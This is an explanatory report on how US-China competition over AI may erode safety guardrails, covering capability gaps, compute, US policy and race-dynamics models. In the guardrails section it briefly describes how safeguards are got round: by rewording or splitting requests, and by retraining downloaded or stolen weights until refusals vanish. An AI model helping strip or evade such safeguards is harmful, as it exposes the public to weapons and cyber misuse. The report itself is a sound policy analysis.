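# State competition over AI and its effect on safety guardrails: the United States, China, Iran and North Korea

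## Who is competing over AI, and what are the guardrails?

In state competition over artificial intelligence (AI), governments and the companies based in their countries try to build more capable AI than their rivals or get more military, economic or political use out of it. The United States and China are the main competitors. A guardrail is any measure that limits what an AI system does, or how people build and release it. Competition could weaken guardrails because a company or government that expects a rival to get ahead may skip a test, drop a rule or release a model early, accepting a risk it would otherwise have refused.

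Some AI company leaders share the worry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Nobody seems to know how large that lead would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer, except the implicit one that a bigger lead is always better.

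### The competitors

Private companies do most AI development. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the American companies that make them include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Chinese models trail American ones by three to nine months, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

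The US and Chinese governments both buy AI, regulate it and want their own industry to win. President Donald Trump began a June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by claiming that the United States leads "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". China's government also regulates its developers, and it backs a domestic chip industry that it hopes will replace American suppliers.

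Iran and North Korea build no frontier models and mostly use what others make. Cost explains much of this. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

Of the four countries, only the United States and China have developers competing to build the most capable AI systems, and the danger is that these developers relax their own safeguards to go faster. The concern with Iran and North Korea is whether the safeguards on American and Chinese models still work once Iranian or North Korean operators get access to them. American and Chinese developers also compete with rivals in their own countries. OpenAI competes with Anthropic at least as directly as it does with DeepSeek, which will make it hard to tell which rival a company had in mind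 when it relaxed a safeguard.

### How developers build a model, and who holds it

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run or alter the model.

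Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, gives the model its general knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the most sought-after of which come from the American company Nvidia. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, Inside Privacy reports. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take roughly 400 million years. Because training needs so many chips, Washington uses export controls to keep the best ones out of China. Export controls are government limits on selling goods, software or technology to named countries or firms.

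In the next stage, post-training, developers show the raw model examples of good answers and reward the behaviour they want. The model also learns to decline certain requests at this stage. Developers then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and release it.

A company can release an AI model in two ways. With a closed-weight model, the weights stay on the company's servers, where the company runs the model and sends answers back to users. The company can therefore read users' requests, block them, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own task and rely on it not changing. But the developer cannot recall the model or see what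 people do with it. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training it, so a state can download and use a capability it could never have produced.

There is a third route to a capable model, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### What American officials mean by "super intelligence"

American government documents from late 2026 may refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to use those terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". In the text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump justifies the change by the "transformative capabilities" of today's systems.

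Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking, and no such system exists, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out. The official term has no such threshold, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have defined, which covers a lot of ordinary software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency, put the heading *Super intelligence* (2017) on a web page it first published nine years before the order.

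The term "super intelligence" also appears in US rules on hardware. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, announced a rule on renting computing power from abroad. The rule covers "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" (BIS, 2026), meaning the AI chips that the United States was already restricting.

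The legal meaning could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. But only Congress can adopt one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Until Congress does, the order changes no statute and puts no duty on any company.

### Three levels of guardrail

**In the model.** If a user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, a model trained to refuse such requests declines. If clever phrasing gets past the refusal, a separate program that checks requests and answers, called a filter, may still block the exchange. In 2025 several developers added such safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps,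 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Whether a safeguard survives the release or theft of a model's weights depends on where it is applied. Filters run on the company's servers, so someone who downloads or steals the weights does not get the filters. Training builds refusals into the weights themselves, but the new owner can train the model further until it stops refusing. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out after release.

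AI companies test their models before release, and many have published rules on what to do with the results. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, name the dangerous capabilities that trigger particular safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. For example, if a test shows that a model can give real help to someone making a weapon, the framework specifies which protections must be in place before anyone outside the company gets access. Companies do sometimes stop a release. In autumn 2026, Business Today reported that OpenAI had cancelled a model launch at the last minute over safety concerns.

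On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments and set up board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary, like the companies' other promises, although the president signed it. Arnold & Porter think such commitments can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign.

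Governments can pass laws, run testing bodies and limit what their own armed forces do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies only "a small number" of legal regimes that have begun to turn safety practices into requirements. Testing is further along. In July 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test in which a model is given a software flaw and must build a working attack from it. For the military, Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 under which commanders and agency heads stay accountable for meeting its obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This is a fairly soft limit because it establishes who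 is accountable for a decision without specifying which decisions a machine may make.

### What would count as erosion

Whether competition erodes guardrails depends on what counts as erosion. At each level, a usable test has to distinguish a weaker safeguard from a change only in wording.

| Level | What would count | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer ships a model with weaker refusals or filters than the last one; a copied or altered model runs without the original's safeguards | A user finds one phrasing that slips past a filter |
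| Company | A company drops a rule from its safety framework, shortens its tests, or releases a model that its own rules would have held back | A company rewrites its framework but keeps the same thresholds and the same duty to stop |
| State | A government repeals a rule, strips a testing body of its tasks or loosens limits on military use; a legislature abandons a safety law | An agency changes its name |

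The copied model differs from the other cases because its safeguards can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, even if the original developer has kept every promise it made.

The last entry in the table already has a real example. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre kept its main work of evaluating models and arranging voluntary agreements with developers. The renaming alone therefore does not meet the test, though critics could fairly read it as a signal.

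Trump's executive order of June 2026 is harder to judge. It set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access and the signed version for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order is weaker than the draft, but it added to the rules already in force, which are the fairer baseline because a draft binds nobody. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it as part of a turn towards caution. The change from the draft may still show the effect of competition. Less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy over concerns that it could dull America's technological edge, as Newsday reported. If that concern also shortened the access period, which is plausible but unproven,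 then competition weakened the guardrail before it took effect. Abandoned bills are even harder to interpret, because most bills fail anyway. They are evidence of competition's effect only if the people who blocked them gave the rival as their reason, or acted as though it were.

The second half of the test is cause. A guardrail can weaken for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, such as because safeguards cost money or a company wants to beat a domestic competitor. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI, he complained of "censorship and regulations" that had held innovators back, which is an argument about domestic politics. There is also public support for stricter AI guardrails, which 71% of those surveyed preferred in a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cites.

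Stated motives are weak evidence on their own, even when people do name China. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any regulation of speed, whatever the real gap between the two countries. A company that wanted to drop a rule for commercial reasons would have a strong incentive to use that argument. The evidence is stronger when the timing fits, when internal documents agree with the public explanation, or when companies and agencies that face less foreign competition kept the same safeguard.

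## How far apart are the United States and China, and do they want the same thing?

The best Chinese AI models of 2026 can do roughly what the best American models could do six to eight months earlier, according to the research institute Epoch AI and US government testers. However, Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded in April that the performance gap "has effectively closed", though the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. The size of the lead matters for guardrails because, according to Amodei, it limits how long American companies can slow down without falling behind.

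### General capability scores

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI, which compiles the index by combining the results of many tests into one score per model, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. The points have no natural unit, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145.

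That comparison runs only to the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later Epoch AI estimate, which put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. (For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months behind closed ones in early 2026.)

This kind of lag measures how old an American model is when a new Chinese model matches it. It can't be used to predict how long Chinese developers will need to match the newest American model. That will take longer than seven months if American progress speeds up or Chinese developers run short of chips.

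Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes a similar index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on it in July 2026 and ninth by September. Kimi K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. By late November the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. These two scores can be compared because they come from the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one for how often a model makes things up, so the scores can't be compared with the summer's, and some of the apparent widening of the gap comes from the change of method.

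Stanford's researchers found almost no gap, with Anthropic's top model just 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the narrowing they describe is in Arena scores. On Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating like those used in chess. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of the rating means little. At a rating of 1,300, about where GPT-4 stood in 2023, a 2.7% lead is 35 points, and by the usual formula voters would prefer the leader's answer about 55% of the time. The models are effectively tied for many everyday uses, but most everyday questions are too easy to show which of the best models is more capable.

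An October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence has a similar weakness. It put the top Chinese models only 3% behind the top American ones on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). When two models do well on most of a test, their average scores don't show how they differ on its hardest part. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

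### Government tests

CAISI tries to deal with this by estimating how hard each task is. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts capability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten.

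OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. A gap of 460 points means odds about 14 times better, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. The individual results show where the gap comes from:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |
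| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Work out abstract patterns | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

The two models score similarly on the first three rows. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls well behind on hacking and on the two non-public tests CAISI used, which developers can't easily train for. Overall, CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

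DeepSeek reported better results, with V4 Pro looking about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests it chose to publish. But it conceded a lag of roughly three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it belongs to the department that writes the export controls, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

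The gap also depends on the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Zhipu model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

CAISI and UK AISI have published only preliminary cyber results for Kimi K3, which came out in July, and these show a wide gap. Their hardest exploit-building test requires an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. NIST reports that Kimi K3 did this for none of 41 software flaws, while the strongest models did it for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. That same month, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for general intelligence.

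The testers switched off the filters around the American models for these comparisons because they wanted to measure the most each model could do. With the filters on, a member of the public who asks an American model to build an attack will often get less help than the scores suggest, so the gap in what an attacker can use is probably smaller.

### Computing power

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

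These shares come from customs and production records, and they describe where chips are. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses compute that counts as Malaysian. Counting by owner doesn't solve this, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in China. Data on Chinese computing sites is also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for them as lower bounds.

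None of this comes close to putting China ahead. China would need millions more chips to catch up with the big American cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply that many.

The United States has seven times as much compute as China but is only about seven months ahead in capability, partly because a developer who follows needs much less compute than one who leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 80 times as much compute to train Grok 3, released in early 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking later that year. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored higher, 145 to 139. Moonshot could draw on several more months of published research, and followers can also gain from distillation. A good part of American compute also goes to serving customers, a business in which Chinese companies are much further behind. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI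 and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Compute is therefore a poor guide to how good Chinese models are today, but a better one to whether Chinese developers can keep up as training gets more expensive. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA he expects the gap to widen in the near term, after new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to delay models from Zhipu and Moonshot.

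### Are they racing for the same thing?

The American government has described its aim as winning. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*.

China's main AI plan of summer 2025 is mostly about spreading the use of AI. In its "AI Plus" policy, issued that August, the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. The policy sets a target for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no target for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

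The heads of Chinese AI companies talk differently. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in September 2025, describing AGI as a step towards superintelligence. These ambitions are much the same as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though founders in both countries have a reason to exaggerate their goals because they need to attract investors and recruits.

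The two governments stress different things, while their leading companies say they want the same thing. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also sees a difference between the governments. It describes "divergent national strategies" behind a contest that it says will shape the balance of power for decades.

Some researchers think that calling the competition a "race" is inaccurate and dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They argued that the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to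 reach superintelligence first, and that American leaders could help bring about such an effort by assuming it existed.

Common Dreams, a left-wing American outlet, makes a cruder version of this case, arguing that executives and officials use the threat from China to sell an AI programme most Americans dislike. It cites the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah against strong local opposition. He said on CNN that anyone who wants China to take over should "just stop building data centers". O'Leary gains from this argument, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

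A Fudan University scholar makes a similar complaint in China's state-run Global Times, accusing Washington of treating the mere narrowing of a technological gap as an attack on its security. He wants the two countries to cooperate on reporting incidents and testing AI agents. He also insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology, which an American official who already believes the two countries are in a race will probably take as confirmation.

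The best reply to the critics is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. Washington restricts chip exports to China, Beijing backs domestic replacements, and DeepSeek and Moonshot sell models that compete with American ones. An American company can lose customers to a Chinese model even if nobody in Beijing cares about superintelligence. This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "race", which implies that whoever comes second loses. If China's government mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, the United States would lose some sales and some of its lead by pausing for a few months at the frontier, but it is much less clear that the pause would do any permanent harm.

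The United States has misjudged a rival's lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence analysts projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes once in office. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. Although the United States was ahead, it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

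The comparison with AI is imperfect, because few American officials believe they are behind at the frontier, and outsiders can test a released model quickly. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But these tests don't settle fears about advantages that haven't yet shown up in released models. Qian examines several of these fears and finds most of them poorly supported. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian argues that the fears persist because people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, which is easy to do when reading a policy document full of adoption targets.

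## Why would a race lead developers to take more risk?

A developer that is ahead in a race may take risks because being more careful would let a rival overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. In the model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which fits Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In most later models, racing also adds risk, but in some of them a bigger lead makes a disaster more likely.

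### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

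Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader wins, and the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, it has to set its own safety just below s − D. That is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so it can expect a payoff of just under s − D.

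The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

If the leader were more careful than this, the follower would gain by overtaking it. Being less careful would only add risk, since the leader is already winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

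With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. If the lead is still 0.2 but enmity is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers the risk to 20% when enmity is 0.5 and to 60% when enmity is 1.

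The leader wins in all of these cases, and it would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so competition has only made the result more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same.

These percentages aren't forecasts. D is the lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause, so a leader with a D of 1 could take every precaution and still finish level with a rival that took none. The American lead is about seven months. If full precautions took 14 months, D would be 0.5, and by the formula an American leader could be completely safe at enmity 0.5 but would run a 50% risk at enmity 1. Nobody can say how large a lead is enough without estimating both the delay and the enmity.

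### More teams and more information

The 2013 paper also covers cases where teams know less about each other. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For μ = 2 and enmity 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
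| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

Surprisingly, teams can take more risk when they know more about their rivals. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, so it mostly doesn't. When every team knows where the others stand, two close rivals can see that they are close and that cutting corners could decide the race. The United States and China are nearer to this last case, at least for released models, which outsiders can test within days.

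Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that more information can also make a race safer. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. They added luck, so that a state's chance of winning depends on how far its score k is ahead of its rival's:

P(state 1 wins) = e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>).

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result for known capabilities approaches the 2013 formula.

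More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage from cutting corners is more likely to settle the outcome. In highly decisive races, states that know each other's capabilities take more risk than states that know only their own, as in the 2013 model when enmity is high. In less decisive races, states that know each other's capabilities take less risk, because those that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

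They illustrate this with Cold War cases. Moscow might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But when the Soviet Union demonstrated its abilities by launching Sputnik, Washington sped up its own satellite programme. The early history of the atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing their results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project. It later tested the bomb even though some physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. These cases make the theory more plausible, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

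It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, meaning how closely results depend on resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But Moonshot's success with far less compute than xAI suggests that the link is loose.

These models leave out some harms of secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

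### When safer technology or a bigger lead backfires

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a less powerful version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

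Making the most powerful version safer makes each use less dangerous, but it also makes states more willing to use it. The second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between 17% and 20%, the leader deploys and the follower waits. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Further improvements would lower it again, since both states would already be deploying.

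This concern about safety research applies only when states are holding a technology back because they think it is too dangerous. When enmity is high, they may be deploying it anyway, and then making it safer makes the world safer. Commercial AI looks closer to the case where deployment is already happening, because companies release new models every few months, though they have held some back. The concern applies more strongly to weapons. Stafford and colleagues point to the major military powers' reluctance to field fully autonomous weapons, which could weaken once the weapons seem safe enough to use, even if they still carry substantial risks.

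Their other main result is that a tie can be safer than a gap, which complicates the case for a bigger lead. In the 2013 model, a tied race is the most dangerous kind. Here, a state that is hopelessly behind gives up, while a state that catches up understands the technology better and can deploy it with less risk. The danger comes from a follower in between, which can win only by deploying something it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. This can happen only if enmity is high and the follower's inferior version has a high chance of working.

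China could be this kind of follower. Its best models are months behind American ones but do almost as well on many tasks, so an inferior version might well be good enough. Enmity is harder to judge, because it depends on what Beijing wants from AI. If Beijing came to believe that second place meant permanent defeat, a moderate American lead could make it more reckless. That matters for export controls, which are partly meant to lengthen that lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against general advice about widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

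### The race as a cooperation problem

Many AI developers say they would be more careful if their rivals were too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

If they mean it, the problem is one of cooperation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to be careful together. The companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by cheating. People can change some of these conditions, for instance by opening development to outside oversight or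 working together on safety research. A lead helps with the fourth, since a company that is well ahead loses less if it is careful and its rivals aren't.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when such restraint could last. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they advanced only as fast as safety knowledge. The slower pace is better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year, because slowing down gives up 5 percentage points of growth. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so either outcome can last.

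When one firm is ahead in this model, the follower races and the leader can pause until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. This is a better argument for the value of a lead than the 2013 formula, because it includes how the leader uses the lead. It also shows that pausing uses up the lead, which the formula leaves out.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. If a firm keeps a new capability internal for a while before release, it can break the understanding and build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which the firms have to stop for good. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Lack of trust has the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has no reason to stop itself.

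So information about rivals makes restraint possible in the later models, although it increased the risk in much of the 2013 model. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't reciprocate a rival's restraint. AI companies make new choices with every system they train, so the later models seem closer to reality on this point. But more information doesn't always help. When firms can detect a stop quickly, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and at intermediate levels of trust this can prevent both from stopping early.

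Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the harm done by racing. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share of compute for research at every lab, and that share were chosen for the labs' joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and most of the benefit is lost. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

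The exact figures deserve little weight. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan attributes most of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest for commercial leadership. But Gan set the strength of that contest to match the scenario's assumption that racing labs spend half their compute on research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces in the model don't, so this finding partly reflects how Gan set up the model. The result about a single lab is more believable, because it follows from its rivals still having something to gain from speed.

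### What happens if the assumptions fail?

A race leads developers to cut corners only if safety work slows them down, and it often does. Testing takes time, researchers and chips, and a company that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to one that doesn't, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But customers also pay for products that work reliably, and companies fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Where safety helps a product sell, competition pushes companies to make it safer, which reverses the model's conclusion.

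This works only for harms that customers can see and care about. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers of an AI system can rarely judge how safe it is, and that some harms fall on people who never bought it. A bank will notice if a model makes up account balances, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers with a pathogen. Competition is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability while weakening safeguards against rare disasters, so evidence about one shouldn't be used to judge the other.

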